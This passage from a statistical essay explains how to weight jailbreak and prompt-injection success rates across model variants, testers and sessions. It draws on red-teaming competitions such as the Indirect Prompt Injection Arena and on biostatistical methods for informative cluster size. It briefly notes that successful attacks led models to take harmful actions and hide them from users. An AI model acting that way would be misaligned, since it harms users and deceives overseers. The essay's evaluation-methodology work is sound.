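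The 12.7% may count only attacks that participants submitted for judging. If the table covers the same 62,137 successes, its denominator would be about 489,000, or one counted attack for every 3.7 chats. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a later competition on the same platform, participants could see a model's response before deciding whether to submit it. They made 271,588 chats and 67,634 submissions, or four chats per submission. Their 8,648 successes were 3.2% of chats and 12.8% of submissions. These similar figures suggest, but do not prove, that the earlier table used submissions. An average that counted all behaviours equally could also exceed 6.49% if participants made relatively few attempts on the easiest behaviours.

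A count of submissions doesn't measure effort alone, because people submit the responses that look promising, so the count also depends on outcomes. If participants submitted a larger share of their indirect attacks than of their direct ones, even the ratio between 27.1% and 5.7% would partly reflect that choice.

### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (March 2026) reports on this later competition, in which 464 people attacked 13 models. An attack counted only if the model carried out a harmful action and its reply met certain conditions, usually that it concealed the action from the user. Participants succeeded in 8.5% of 19,600 attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.5% of 12,000 on Claude Opus 4.5. The developers have since replaced both models.

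In this pair the weaker model received more attempts, the reverse of the pattern in 2025. The pooled rate is 5.5% and the equal-variant rate is 4.5%, so pooling makes the models look more vulnerable. An analyst who assumed that testers always concentrate on hard targets would have expected pooling to make them look less vulnerable.

Two models are weak evidence about all thirteen, though. The average was between about 18,500 and 20,900 attempts per model, depending on which of the paper's totals one uses, so Gemini 2.5 Pro received a fairly ordinary number of attempts. Claude Opus 4.5 received unusually few, roughly 60% of the average.

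The organisers tried to keep participants' beliefs about the models and the order of the menu from influencing which models they chose. They gave the models anonymous names, drew a new set of names for each participant, and listed the models alphabetically by those names. The default model was the first on the list, so it was effectively random. Because the names differed between participants, nobody could usefully tell others that a model with a certain name was easy to jailbreak.

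Random defaults balance out over many people, but the 50 most active participants in this competition accounted for about 88% of all activity, or nearly 4,800 attempts each. The other 414 averaged about 80. If each model was equally likely to come first, it would be the default for about four of those 50 people on average, with a standard deviation of nearly two. Some models could easily have been the default for one or two heavy users and others for six or seven. One heavy user's habits could therefore change a model's total by thousands of attempts.

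The paper argues that uneven attention does not explain the differences in vulnerability. Most models had between 130 and 160 different attackers, and models with higher success rates did not clearly have more of them. Every model except GPT-5.1 also received enough attempts to pass the point, somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000, at which successes on several models began to come faster. These are reasonable arguments that the ranking of models is real, but they do not show that the number of attempts was unrelated to vulnerability, because models with similar numbers of attackers can still receive different numbers of attempts.

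If both models had between 130 and 160 attackers, attackers averaged roughly 120 to 150 attempts each on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 75 to 92 on Claude Opus 4.5. This difference suggests that something that happened after people began led them to persist longer with Gemini, the weaker model. They may have become discouraged on Opus or reused a working attack on Gemini. A few heavy users could also have produced the difference by chance.

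Participants had less opportunity to attack some other models because GPT-5.1 entered late, three models did not support images, and SecAlign-70B was temporarily unavailable in the middle of the competition. The organisers also deleted duplicate attacks on the same model and behaviour, which reduces the recorded count most where participants repeated themselves. Data cleaning can therefore contribute to unequal cluster sizes.

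For most of the competition, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, concludes that more effort always produced more breaks. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a blog post from the US government centre that helped analyse the data, reports that models differed sharply in how many successful attacks participants found. Participants found about 28 times as many successful attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro as on Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini's success rate was 17 times as high, and it received roughly 1.6 times as many attempts, which accounts for the rest of the difference.

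The paper says that because effort was so uneven across models and strategies, readers should not treat the absolute rates as measures of security in real deployment, and that the next round should reduce the unevenness. Gray Swan plans to repeat the competition quarterly. If it publishes attempts by model and date each time, analysts could check whether the reversal between 2025 and 2026 reflects different rules or just different participants.

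### Evidence from other campaigns

Attempts were more unevenly distributed on Crucible, the platform of security challenges behind *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*. The hardest challenge received about a quarter of all attempts but yielded only about 17 successes. Excluding it would raise the pooled success rate from 1.97% to 2.6%. Hard challenges may have accumulated more attempts because people leave a challenge once they solve it. The timing is consistent with this explanation, since people who solved a challenge spent a median of 22 minutes on it, compared with 42 minutes for those who failed.

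Before explaining why a target attracted so many attempts, an analyst should check how many people made them and repeat the calculation without the heaviest user. On Crucible, a single user made 37,698 attempts, nearly 18% of the total, while the median user made 18. If all of that user's attempts had been on the hardest challenge, they would make up two thirds of its count. Automation makes this check more important, because a script can add thousands of attempts with few further decisions by the person running it.

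Data from LLMail-Inject, a prompt-injection competition that ran from December 2024 to February 2025, have a more useful structure. Microsoft's *Announcing the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2024) describes 40 levels, each combining a document retrieval method, one of two language models and a particular defence. With attempts by level, an analyst could hold the model constant and check whether people made more attempts against stronger defences, or hold the defence constant and compare the models. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025) presents the data as a resource for other researchers as well as for the company.

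Incentives differ between platforms, so the pattern of attempts on one may not hold on another. Gray Swan's *Proving Ground*, a weekly arena, awards ten points for every successful break and gives special recognition to the first person to break all of a week's behaviours on a model. People who want that recognition have a reason to start with whichever model looks easiest.

Outages can affect success rates as well as attempt counts. *Adaptive Adversaries* describes a competition with 18,422 recorded battles between attacking and defending systems. In 838 of them, the attacker won because of an infrastructure fault. These wins exaggerated the differences between defenders, whose rates spanned 44.7 percentage points before the analysts removed the affected battles and 26.5 points afterward.

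### Testing for informative cluster size

The simplest check is to plot each variant's success rate against its number of attempts, as Nevalainen and colleagues recommend for clustered data. The next is to compare the pooled rate with the equal-variant rate. In their example, 333 people with spinal cord injuries left a rehabilitation programme when their recovery reached a plateau. The more severely impaired patients had more room to improve, stayed longer and took more walking tests. Average walking speed was 0.439 metres per second if every test counted equally and 0.493 if every patient did.

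A third estimate from the same data used only each patient's first test and gave an average speed of 0.373. When the order of observations within a cluster doesn't matter, the first observation and the cluster average have the same expected value. Here they differed because patients improved between tests. A red-teaming analyst can similarly compare the success rate of first attempts with the average of the sessions' own success rates. A large gap means that testers learned, stopped after succeeding, or both.

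*Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) reports success rates for attacks replayed against three models, weighted in two ways. Counting each group of attacks equally, instead of pooling all the replays, raised the success rate from 10.8% to 16.6% on Claude Opus and from 19.4% to 29.5% on GPT-5.4, but lowered it from 60.8% to 51.4% on Gemini. An analyst therefore could not have corrected all three pooled rates by assuming that pooling always errs in the same direction.

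Researchers can use formal tests to assess whether such a gap could be due to chance. In 2005, Benhin, Rao and Scott proposed one that divides the difference between the weighted and unweighted estimates by its standard error. Nevalainen, Oja and Datta later developed a balanced bootstrap, which checks whether the real dataset looks unusual beside artificial ones in which cluster size is uninformative. This method assumes that the order of observations within a cluster does not matter, so it is unsuitable when testers stop after a success.

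Lee, Harhay and Li (2026), in *Saturation in G*, add cluster size to the regression model for cluster-randomised trials. In their simulations, this had more power to detect informative cluster size than other consistent methods. Their theory defines a cluster's size as the number of people in it when the trial begins. Testers can add attempts in response to results, so the theory's guarantee does not carry over to campaigns where they do this.

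They also point out that cluster size may be related to outcomes without the treatment or to the size of the treatment's effect, and that only the second relationship makes the two average effects differ. Suppose a new filter lowers every variant's jailbreak rate by five percentage points. Even if testers spent far more time on the resistant variants, the average improvement is five points under any weights, provided the analyst uses the same weights before and after.

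### Why these tests miss large problems

All of these tests depend mainly on the number of clusters, and a campaign may have very few. For an ordinary correlation test with $K$ variants, the correlation must reach

$r = \dfrac{t}{\sqrt{K - 2 + t^2}}$

where $t$ is the critical value for $K-2$ degrees of freedom. At the usual 5% level, that means 0.55 for 13 variants, 0.42 for 22 and 0.95 for four. If the true correlation were 0.5, a test on 13 variants would detect it only about 40% of the time. More attempts on each variant would make the individual rates more precise but would not change these thresholds.

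In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, for example, the correlation between the models' scores on a science test and their vulnerability was −0.31 (p = 0.3), which the paper calls weak and not statistically significant. With 13 models, a 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.74 to 0.29, so the data are compatible with a strong negative relationship as well as with none. The same caution applies to the finding of no clear correlation between vulnerability and the number of attackers.

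The correlation's p-value is a poor guide to whether the choice of weighting matters. In the running example, the correlation of −0.789 is not statistically significant (p = 0.21), although the pooled and equal-variant rates differ by a factor of three. In the 2025 competition, the correlation of −0.47 is significant, although the rates differ by only 0.19 points.

One problem is that the tests treat the variants as a sample from a larger population. For A to D, the gap between the two rates is 11.6 points. If the four are a random sample of variants, the gap's standard error is about 6.6 points, and it could plausibly be due to chance. If they are the only variants of interest, the remaining uncertainty comes from the attempts on each, and the standard error is about 1.7 points, assuming fixed budgets and independent attempts. The gap is then nearly seven standard errors from zero, so the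 choice of weights clearly matters for those four variants.

A test that finds no relationship between a variant's number of attempts and its jailbreak rate therefore doesn't justify pooling. Nevalainen and colleagues note that estimates weighting clusters (here, variants) equally remain valid when cluster size is uninformative, though they may be less precise. Reporting both the pooled and the equally weighted rate is easier than explaining why one was left out.

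### The trap in comparing success rates with attempts

When testers stop after a success, a plot of success rate against number of attempts can show a strong relationship even if every variant is equally vulnerable, because the number of attempts is also the denominator of the success rate.

In the running example, every variant has twenty successes, so its observed rate is $20/n_i$. Plotting these rates against the attempt counts on logarithmic scales puts the four points on a straight line, with a correlation of −1. They would lie on the same line if all four variants had a true rate of 5% and the testers had been luckier on some than on others. The line therefore gives no information about whether the variants differ, although the spread of the attempt counts does.

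The effect is strongest in short sessions. Suppose every attempt on every variant succeeds with probability 30%, and testers stop at a success or after two attempts. Sessions with one attempt all have a success rate of 100%, because testers stop after one attempt only if it succeeds. Sessions with two attempts always begin with a failure, and the second attempt succeeds 30% of the time, so their average success rate is 15%. An analyst comparing the two groups would find a large difference even though all the variants are equally vulnerable.

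Here, cluster size is related to the outcomes but not to the underlying tendency. A formal test may correctly show that cluster size is informative in that sense, but it would be a mistake to conclude that testers chose to spend more effort on the safer variants. Weighting by one over the number of attempts would then give extra influence to the sessions that ended early because the tester happened to succeed.

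### Relating early outcomes to later effort

A better approach is to measure the outcome and the effort from separate parts of the log. The simplest version is to check, after each attempt, whether the tester continued. Suppose the 400 attempts on variant C came from 40 sessions and included 20 successes and 380 failures. If 18 of the successes ended a session but only 22 of the failures did, testers quit after 90% of successes and 6% of failures, so they were clearly responding to results. If they had quit after about 10% of each, session length would show no sign of depending on the latest result.

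Testers may also respond to a run of results, especially a long run of failures. To check for this, the analyst can choose a fixed point, such as the fifth attempt, and compare the results up to that point with the number of attempts after it. Suppose that in 8 of the same 40 sessions, testers had a success by the fifth attempt and made an average of 0.5 attempts after it, while in the other 32 they made an average of 6.5. The analyst needs to keep sessions that ended before the fifth attempt and count them as having zero later attempts, because dropping them would remove most of the testers who stopped after an early success.

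Both comparisons should stay within a variant. Across variants, early outcomes could predict later effort simply because the planners had guessed which variants were weak and set the budgets accordingly. That explanation is much weaker within variant C, where everyone faces the same model. Staying within one variant also avoids the problem of small numbers, since 40 sessions on C can be enough to show a pattern when four variants are too few.

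Differences between goals and testers can still mislead. An easy goal may produce an early success and also need little further work, and skilled testers may stop at different points than beginners. Comparing sessions on the same goal or by the same person helps. It is also useful to record whether early success is followed by fewer or more attempts. Testers who quit after succeeding make more attempts on resistant models, as in the 2025 competition, while testers who continue where they are succeeding make more attempts on vulnerable ones, as with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

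To detect belief-driven allocation, the analyst needs data on effort that no recorded result could have influenced, such as written budgets, assigned sessions and each tester's first choice of variant. If testers' first choices favour the variants that later prove resistant, beliefs probably influenced those choices, unless the menu listed those variants first. If both beliefs and outcomes drove allocation, the campaign will show both patterns, and the analyst can then separate the effort testers planned from the effort they added later.

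## Weighting when attempts follow beliefs about vulnerability

Suppose the testers in the running example decided in advance how many attempts to make on each variant, based on how vulnerable they expected it to be, and kept to those numbers regardless of the results. The attempt counts are then strongly related to the variants' jailbreak rates but unaffected by luck during testing. The expected number of successes on variant $i$ is $n_ip_i$, so the observed rate $x_i/n_i$ is an unbiased estimate of $p_i$, even if the testers' expectations were wrong.

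Biostatisticians built their methods for this situation. If the analyst only wants an overall rate, these methods take more work than averaging the four percentages and give the same result. They are useful because they also work in regressions, where the analyst may want to adjust for goals or compare types of attack and can't simply take an average.

### Drawing one attempt per variant

Within-cluster resampling, Hoffman, Sen and Weinberg's 2001 method, repeatedly analyzes random samples containing one attempt per variant. Xu, Shaw and Barnett (2019) set out the steps in *Novel Non-Negative Variance Estimator for (Modified) Within-Cluster Resampling*. For the example campaign, the analyst randomly draws one of the 50 attempts on A, one of the 100 on B, one of the 400 on C and one of the 1,000 on D, then calculates the success rate among these four attempts as if they were the whole study.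 The analyst puts the attempts back, repeats the process many times and averages the results.

A single draw is too noisy to be much use. About 45% of draws contain no successes and give a rate of 0%, another 44% contain one success and give 25%, and the rest give 50% or more. The average over all two billion possible draws is exactly the equal-variant rate, 16.75%. Averaging 1,000 draws still leaves a simulation error of about half a percentage point, and reducing it to a tenth of a point takes roughly 30,000 draws.

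The method works because D contributes one attempt to every draw, just as A does, so the size of D's budget cannot affect D's influence. Lee, Kim and Skinner (2019) apply the same idea to more complex models in *Within-cluster resampling for multilevel models under informative cluster size*. They draw a fixed number of observations from each cluster so that they don't need a correct model of how cluster sizes arise.

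### Weighting by one over the number of attempts

Any given attempt on A appears in one draw out of 50, and any given attempt on D in one out of 1,000. The analyst can therefore skip the drawing and give each attempt a weight equal to its chance of selection. Williamson, Datta and Satten (2003), in *Marginal Analyses of Clustered Data When Cluster Size Is Informative*, proposed this shortcut. Let $y_{ij}$ be 1 if the $j$th attempt on variant $i$ succeeded and 0 if it failed. The estimate is the value of $\mu$ that solves

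$\displaystyle\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{j=1}^{n_i}(y_{ij}-\mu)=0$

The inner sum equals $x_i - n_i\mu$, and dividing by $n_i$ leaves $x_i/n_i - \mu$, so the solution is the plain average of the variants' rates. In the example, the twenty successes on A have a weight of 1/50 each and contribute 0.40. Those on B, C and D contribute 0.20, 0.05 and 0.02, for a total of 0.67. The weights of all 1,550 attempts add up to 4, so the estimate is 0.67/4, which is again 16.75%.

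Removing the factor $1/n_i$ from this equation gives the pooled rate. Replacing it with $w_i/n_i$ gives the overall rate for any weights $w_i$ the analyst chooses. For example, under the usage shares from the earlier table, each attempt on A has a weight of 0.02/50, each attempt on D has a weight of 0.70/1,000, and the overall rate is 4.8%.

For a regression, the single rate $\mu$ becomes a rate $\mu_{ij}$ that depends on explanatory variables through coefficients $\beta$. McGee, Kioumourtzoglou and colleagues (2019), in *On the Interplay Between Exposure Misclassification and Informative Cluster Size*, write the equation as

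$\displaystyle\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{j=1}^{n_i}\frac{\partial\mu_{ij}}{\partial\beta}\,\frac{y_{ij}-\mu_{ij}}{v_{ij}}=0$

where $v_{ij}$ is the variance of the outcome. This is the equation that ordinary logistic regression solves, with a weight of $1/n_i$ on each attempt, so any software that accepts weights can fit it.

To see why the two methods agree, let $U_{ij}(\beta)$ be the contribution of attempt $j$ on variant $i$ to this equation. In resampling, the analyst picks a random attempt $J_i$ from each variant, solves $\sum_i U_{iJ_i}(\beta)=0$, and averages the solutions over many draws. Averaging the equations over all possible draws instead gives $\sum_i \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_j U_{ij}(\beta)=0$, which is the weighted equation. The methods therefore differ only in whether the averaging happens before or after solving. For a plain success rate the order makes no difference, because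 the solution is a linear function of the outcomes. For log-odds the results differ, but the difference disappears with many variants, because the draws then give nearly the same success rate and log-odds are almost linear in the success rate over such a narrow range.

Resampling and weighting agree only when there are many variants, and making more attempts on each variant does not make up for having few. With four variants, the 45% of draws that contain no successes have log-odds of minus infinity, so the average log-odds across draws does not exist. The weighted equation still gives log-odds of −1.60, equivalent to 16.75%. Williamson and colleagues' simulations also favoured weighting over resampling in small samples. The usual variance formula for resampling can give negative answers. In one of Xu and colleagues' simulated datasets, with 30 observations in each cluster, resampling would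 have needed more than 625,000 draws to give a stable result. Resampling is a good way to explain the weights, but there is little reason to run it.

### What standard software does instead

Many analysts faced with clustered data reach for one of two other tools. A mixed-effects model gives each variant a random deviation from a common average. Generalised estimating equations with an "exchangeable" correlation structure assume that any two attempts on the same variant have the same correlation, $\rho$. Both tools choose their weights for precision. If a single outcome has variance $\sigma^2$, the average of $n$ equally correlated outcomes has variance $\sigma^2[1+(n-1)\rho]/n$, and weighting each variant by the inverse of this gives it a weight proportional to

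$\dfrac{n_i}{1+(n_i-1)\rho}$

*Cluster randomised trials with a binary outcome* applies the same reasoning to log-odds, adding the variance between clusters to the sampling variance within each. (The inverse-variance figure of 2.7% given earlier assumed that all four variants shared one rate, so it left out the variance between them.)

With $\rho$ = 0.05, the weights for A to D are 14.5, 16.8, 19.1 and 19.6. The table compares the resulting shares with those from other analyses of the same log.

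| Analysis | A | B | C | D | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights, no correlation | 3.2% | 6.5% | 25.8% | 64.5% | 5.2% |
| No weights, exchangeable correlation | 20.7% | 24.0% | 27.3% | 28.0% | 15.0% |
| Weights of $1/n_i$, no correlation | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 16.75% |
| Weights of $1/n_i$, exchangeable correlation | 55.2% | 32.0% | 9.1% | 3.7% | 29.0% |

The 15.0% differs from both the pooled rate and the equal-variant rate, and few readers, if any, would want D to count 1.35 times as much as A. Kahan and colleagues stress that a larger sample does not remove this bias. In their fictional trial, the true answer is 1.4 for the average participant and 3 for the average cluster, but a mixed model with $\rho$ = 0.05 would converge to about 2.2.

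The result also depends on $\rho$, which the software estimates from the data. The formula gives the pooled rate at $\rho$ = 0, 11.5% at 0.01, and the equal-variant rate at 1. A standard analysis-of-variance estimate of $\rho$ for the example campaign is about 0.21, which gives 16.3%. Lee and Li (2025) point out in *How Should Parallel Cluster Randomized Trials With a Baseline Period be Analyzed?* that switching to a different outcome can unintentionally change the estimand. A red-teamer who rescored the same log with a stricter judge would get a different $\rho$ and therefore different weights on the variants, so part of the change in the overall rate would come from the weights.

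In large campaigns, the default analysis often gives a result close to the equal-variant rate when the clusters are variants, because every variant's weight is close to $1/\rho$ once $n_i\rho$ is well above 1. In the 2025 Agent Red Teaming competition, the standard deviation of the models' success rates was only about 1.4 percentage points, which implies a $\rho$ of about 0.006. Even so, o3, with 13,958 chats, would have had about 99% of the weight of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with 118,905. If the analyst names sessions as the clusters instead, the result can be close to the pooled rate. For example, at $\rho$ = 0.05, a session of ten attempts counts 6.9 times as much as a session of one.

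The last row of the table shows the result of adding inverse weights to an exchangeable model. Each variant's weight becomes $1/(1+(n_i-1)\rho)$, so variants with more attempts count less, and the overall rate rises to 29.0%. Wang, Turner and colleagues (2022) warn against this combination in *Two weights make a wrong*. They found that, for the cluster average, only inverse-size weights with an independence structure (software that treats attempts as uncorrelated when it computes the estimate) always gave valid results. The standard errors must still account for the correlation.

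Lee and Li found one partial exception. In trials that measure the same clusters before and after half of them receive a treatment, an exchangeable model with inverse-size weights was nearly unbiased for the cluster average, because the implied weights vary by at most a factor of two. For variants with 50 and 1,000 attempts in each period and $\rho$ = 0.05, the implied weights would be 0.58 and 0.50. But the bias returned when the model included a separate random effect for each cluster in each period. A red team that attacks the same variants before and after adding a filter can avoid this problem by calculating each variant's change and averaging the changes.

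### A real case: the TRIGGER trial

Until recently, it was unclear whether these differences matter in practice, even in medicine. Kahan, Li and colleagues (2023) knew of no documented case of informative cluster size in a cluster-randomised trial, so in *Informative cluster size in cluster-randomised trials* they reanalysed the TRIGGER trial. TRIGGER compared two policies for giving blood transfusions to patients with acute bleeding in the upper gut. Its clusters were six hospitals with 91 to 201 patients each.

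They estimated the treatment effect on 17 outcomes in three ways: counting patients equally, counting hospitals equally, and using a mixed model or estimating equations with an exchangeable correlation structure. The first two estimates differed by more than 10% on five outcomes. The largest gap was in patients' ratings of their own health, where the effect was 4.15 points with patients counted equally and 2.84 with hospitals counted equally. The mixed model gave 3.23, between the two, as its weighting formula would suggest. For blood clots and related events in hospital, the odds ratio was 0.43 with patients counted equally and 0.33 with hospitals counted equally.

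This evidence is suggestive at best. The confidence interval for the estimate of 4.15 runs from −3.37 to 11.66, which includes the other two estimates. In the team's simulations, a gap as large as the one on the health scale arose by chance 19% of the time when cluster size was uninformative. Five or more gaps above 10% arose only 4.8% of the time, which is more persuasive, and all five gaps in the real data went in the same direction. However, 46% of patients had no data on the health scale, and 46% had none on one of the other four outcomes. If the missing patients had unusually good or bad results in some hospitals, that alone could have produced the gap.

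The case for weighting is easier to make in red-teaming than in TRIGGER. TRIGGER's largest hospital had 2.2 times as many patients as its smallest, while variant D has 20 times as many attempts as variant A. Kahan and colleagues also report that nobody had reason to suspect informative cluster size when designing TRIGGER, whereas red-team planners create it deliberately when they allocate attempts by expected vulnerability.

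### What equal weights cost

The equal-variant rate is less precise than the pooled rate. In the example, assuming fixed budgets and independent attempts, its standard error is 2.0 percentage points, compared with 0.5 for the pooled rate. Nearly three quarters of the equal-variant rate's variance comes from the 50 attempts on A.

With only a handful of variants, a test of whether weights are needed will often miss an important relationship between the number of attempts and vulnerability, and the analyst would then choose the biased method with false confidence. *Evaluating Informative Cluster Size in Cluster Randomized Trials* (2025) develops such tests because exchangeable methods are unbiased and notably more efficient when cluster size is uninformative. Kahan and colleagues add that a high correlation within clusters increases both the efficiency gained from exchangeable methods and their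 possible bias.

*Efficient Estimation Methods for Informative Cluster Size Data* (Chiang and Lee, 2008) proposes a version of resampling meant to recover some precision without changing the target. The analyst draws several observations from each cluster instead of one, up to the size of the smallest cluster, and fits a model that allows for the correlation among them. In the example, each draw could include 50 attempts from each variant. Efficiency improves if the correlation model is right and every cluster has at least two members. In Xu and colleagues' simulations with 1,000 clusters, drawing more observations increased statistical power, especially when the correlation was strong.

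The method does not make the estimate of a single overall rate more precise, though. Each draw takes the same number of attempts from every variant, so the exchangeable weights are equal whatever $\rho$ is, and the average over draws is 16.75% with the same standard error as before. The method can improve precision only in regressions on something that varies within a variant, such as whether a prompt was in plain English or in code.

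Those regressions can also make the method biased, as Pavlou, Seaman and Copas (2013) showed in *An Examination of a Method for Marginal Inference*. This had not been clear when Chiang and Lee proposed the method. Pavlou, Seaman and Copas also gave conditions on the data and the correlation structure that prevent the bias. In a related warning, Seaman and colleagues note that estimating equations with a correlation structure generally assume that an attempt's expected outcome depends on its own characteristics and not on those of other attempts in the cluster. Red-teamers might violate this assumption. If they saved coded prompts for the variants they thought were strong, the share of coded prompts on a variant would help to predict the outcome of every attempt on it, including the plain ones. Drawing equal numbers of attempts from each variant does not change that.

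In Xu and colleagues' analysis of patients with schizophrenia, the coefficient relating weekend routine to anxiety changed with the number of observations drawn per patient. It was −1.83 with one observation, −1.59 with two and −1.46 with five, while ordinary unweighted estimating equations gave −0.85. Some of this may be noise, but a steady shift towards the unweighted estimate is a reason to check the assumptions before preferring the more precise estimate.

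Trimming, a cruder remedy, caps the weight of any single attempt. If the cap in the example is 1/100, A's attempts lose half their weight and the other variants' attempts keep theirs. The overall rate becomes 13.4%, and its standard error falls from 2.0 points to 1.5. Since the target was 16.75%, trimming reduces the standard error by half a point but adds 3.3 points of bias. Trimming would help if A had received only five attempts, two of them successful. The untrimmed standard error would then be 5.6 points, and halving A's weight would reduce the typical total error, including bias, to about 4.7. In practice the analyst does not know the true rates and cannot calculate the bias, so it is safest to set the cap before seeing the results and to report the untrimmed rate as well.

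### Comparing groups of variants

Pooling attempts can make two groups of variants, such as those with and without a new safety filter, appear to differ in vulnerability when they don't. Slides from NIAID, the US infectious-disease institute, describe a hypothetical trial of a useless treatment in which doctors see the sickest half of the control patients more often than everyone else. If every visit counts equally, the controls look sicker than the treated patients. In the same way, a useless filter would look effective if testers concentrated on the weakest unfiltered variants. Weighting each attempt by $1/n_i$ removes the problem.

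Some analysts would instead control for the number of attempts in the regression. Seaman and colleagues advise caution, because this changes the question and can introduce new bias. In their dental example, poor hygiene and poor diet both cause tooth loss. Among people with the same number of teeth, those with good hygiene are therefore more likely to have a poor diet, so the comparison understates the benefit of hygiene. The same problem would arise if testers spent more time on filtered variants and also on variants from developers with a reputation for robust models. An unfiltered variant that received as many attempts as a filtered one would then probably come from such a developer, so comparing the two would understate the benefit of the filter.

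Groups may also differ in ways unrelated to testing. In this hypothetical set of ten variants, the filter lowers the jailbreak rate by ten percentage points in both small and large models, but developers have mostly put it on large ones.

| | Small models | Large models |
|---|---|---|
| With filter | 1 variant, 20% | 4 variants, 10% |
| Without filter | 4 variants, 30% | 1 variant, 20% |

Counting variants equally, the average is 12% with the filter and 28% without, a difference of 16 points. A doubly weighted equation corrects this by multiplying $1/n_i$ by a second weight, the inverse of the probability that a variant of that size belongs to its group. The one small filtered variant had a probability of 1/5 and gets a weight of 5, while the four large ones had a probability of 4/5 and get 1.25 each. The averages become 15% and 25%, which gives the correct difference of 10 points. Seaman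 and colleagues note that the method needs a correct model for those probabilities and no unmeasured differences between the groups. It also gives one variant half the total weight in the filtered group's average.

For characteristics that vary from attempt to attempt, Huang and Leroux proposed a different kind of double weighting, which weights each observation by one over the number of observations in its cluster that share its category. In the earlier table of goals, attempts at easy goals succeeded six times as often as attempts at hard ones, on both B and C. Pooling the attempts gives a ratio of 7.4, and so does weighting them by $1/n_i$, because most attempts at easy goals were on the weaker variant. Huang and Leroux's weights give success rates of 25% for easy goals and 4.2% for hard ones, the correct ratio of six.

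This requires attempts in every category on every variant. For data with gaps, Huang and Leroux offered a version that uses the expected number of attempts in each category instead of the actual number. Seaman and colleagues showed that its estimates describe imaginary larger clusters with no gaps, and that they depend on which variables the analyst uses to predict the expected numbers. For a model that cannot process images, the imaginary cluster would include image attacks.

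None of these weights help if the log misidentifies the variants. McGee and colleagues studied a similar problem in data on 106,198 children of American nurses, where reports of exposure to a drug in the womb were less accurate in large families. They showed that errors related to cluster size can weaken, exaggerate or reverse an apparent effect. A developer who updates a model without changing its name could cause such errors in a red-team log, most likely for the variants tested longest.

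### Combining weights for variants, goals and testers

To balance variants and goal types at once, an analyst can give each attempt on variant $i$ with goal type $g$ a weight of $w_iq_g/n_{ig}$, where $w_i$ is the chosen weight of the variant, $q_g$ is the chosen share of the goal type, and $n_{ig}$ is the number of attempts on that combination. These weights give the standardised rate from earlier, and they can also be used in a regression.

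The analyst still has to choose deliberately which units count equally. Lee, Forbes and colleagues (2025) make this point about crossover trials, where each cluster goes through several periods. In *What is estimated in cluster randomized crossover trials with informative sizes?*, they distinguish averages over individuals, clusters, periods and combinations of cluster and period. If we treat variants as clusters and goal types as periods, the data on B and C give four different overall rates.

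| What counts equally | Overall rate for B and C |
|---|---|
| Each attempt | 8.0% |
| Each variant | 12.5% |
| Each goal type | 14.75% |
| Each combination of variant and goal type | 14.6% |

Adding testers to the weighting is riskier. To count testers equally within each combination, the analyst replaces $1/n_{ig}$ with one over the number of testers who worked on it, multiplied by one over the number of attempts that tester made on it. Suppose one person made 36 of the 40 attempts at hard goals on B without success, and another made the other four and succeeded twice. B's rate on hard goals would rise from 5% to 25% because the second tester's four attempts would count as much as the first tester's 36. That might be appropriate if the analyst wants to estimate a typical attacker's success rate and has many testers to average over. With only two testers, it mostly magnifies chance differences.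 Each additional factor makes the weights more uneven, so analysts should check the largest weights before they look at the result.

### When inverse weights are valid

The argument for inverse weights depends on the attempts on a variant being interchangeable, so that a random one can represent them all. If testers improved with practice, the attempts would not be interchangeable. The fifty attempts on A would all come from beginners, while most of the thousand on D would come from people who had learned what works, and no weight that depends only on $n_i$ could make the two rates comparable.

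Attempts missing from the log do not necessarily bias the estimate. Seaman and colleagues show that inverse weights still give the right average for the complete clusters if every member of a cluster was equally likely to go missing. An outage that erased a random half of the attempts on C and none of those on D would therefore cause no bias, provided the analyst divides by the number of attempts that remain. But if testers tended not to log failed attempts, the rates would be too high and weighting could not correct them.

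The number of variants the method needs depends on the claim. For a claim about four named variants, four are enough, because each observed rate is unbiased and so is their average. Lee and Li similarly prove that the weighted estimator in their trials is unbiased in expectation as well as in the limit of many clusters. For a claim about other variants, the usual theory assumes many more. Standard errors are also a difficulty because, according to *Estimating Marginal Odds Ratios for Cluster Randomized Trials*, no research has yet established whether those from weighted independence equations are unbiased.

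Inverse weights also require that the number of attempts did not depend on the recorded results. Planners may use any belief about a variant to set its budget, however accurate, but if testers stop because they have just succeeded, $x_i/n_i$ is no longer an unbiased estimate of $p_i$. In many campaigns, testers will complete a planned budget and then continue on the variants where results seemed promising. The planned attempts still meet the condition, so the analyst can apply the weights to those alone.

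## Correcting the rate when results decide how long testing continues

When testers stop at the first success, the shortest runs are those in which an attempt happened to work early. The standard correction, which weights each attempt by one over the size of its cluster, can give those runs far too much influence and may be worse than no correction.

How much worse depends on what the analyst treats as a cluster. Suppose first that attempts are independent and that every attempt on a given variant has the same chance of success, regardless of who makes it or how many came before.

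### Sessions that stop at the first success

A tester attacks a variant until an attempt succeeds, which takes $T$ attempts. The session's own success rate is $1/T$. The chance that the first success comes on attempt $t$ is $p(1-p)^{t-1}$, so the expected value of the session's rate is

$E(1/T) = \displaystyle\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{t}\,p(1-p)^{t-1} = \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^t}{t} = \frac{p\ln(1/p)}{1-p}$

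The last step uses the series $-\ln(1-x) = x + x^2/2 + x^3/3 + \dots$ with $x = 1-p$. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2019) uses the same formula as its first example of bias from stopping.

If the true rate is 1%, the expected session rate is 4.7%. One session in a hundred succeeds on the first attempt and is recorded as 100%. Fewer than a tenth of sessions succeed within ten attempts, but they contribute 2.9 of the 4.7 percentage points. Running more sessions doesn't correct this, because their average approaches 4.7%.

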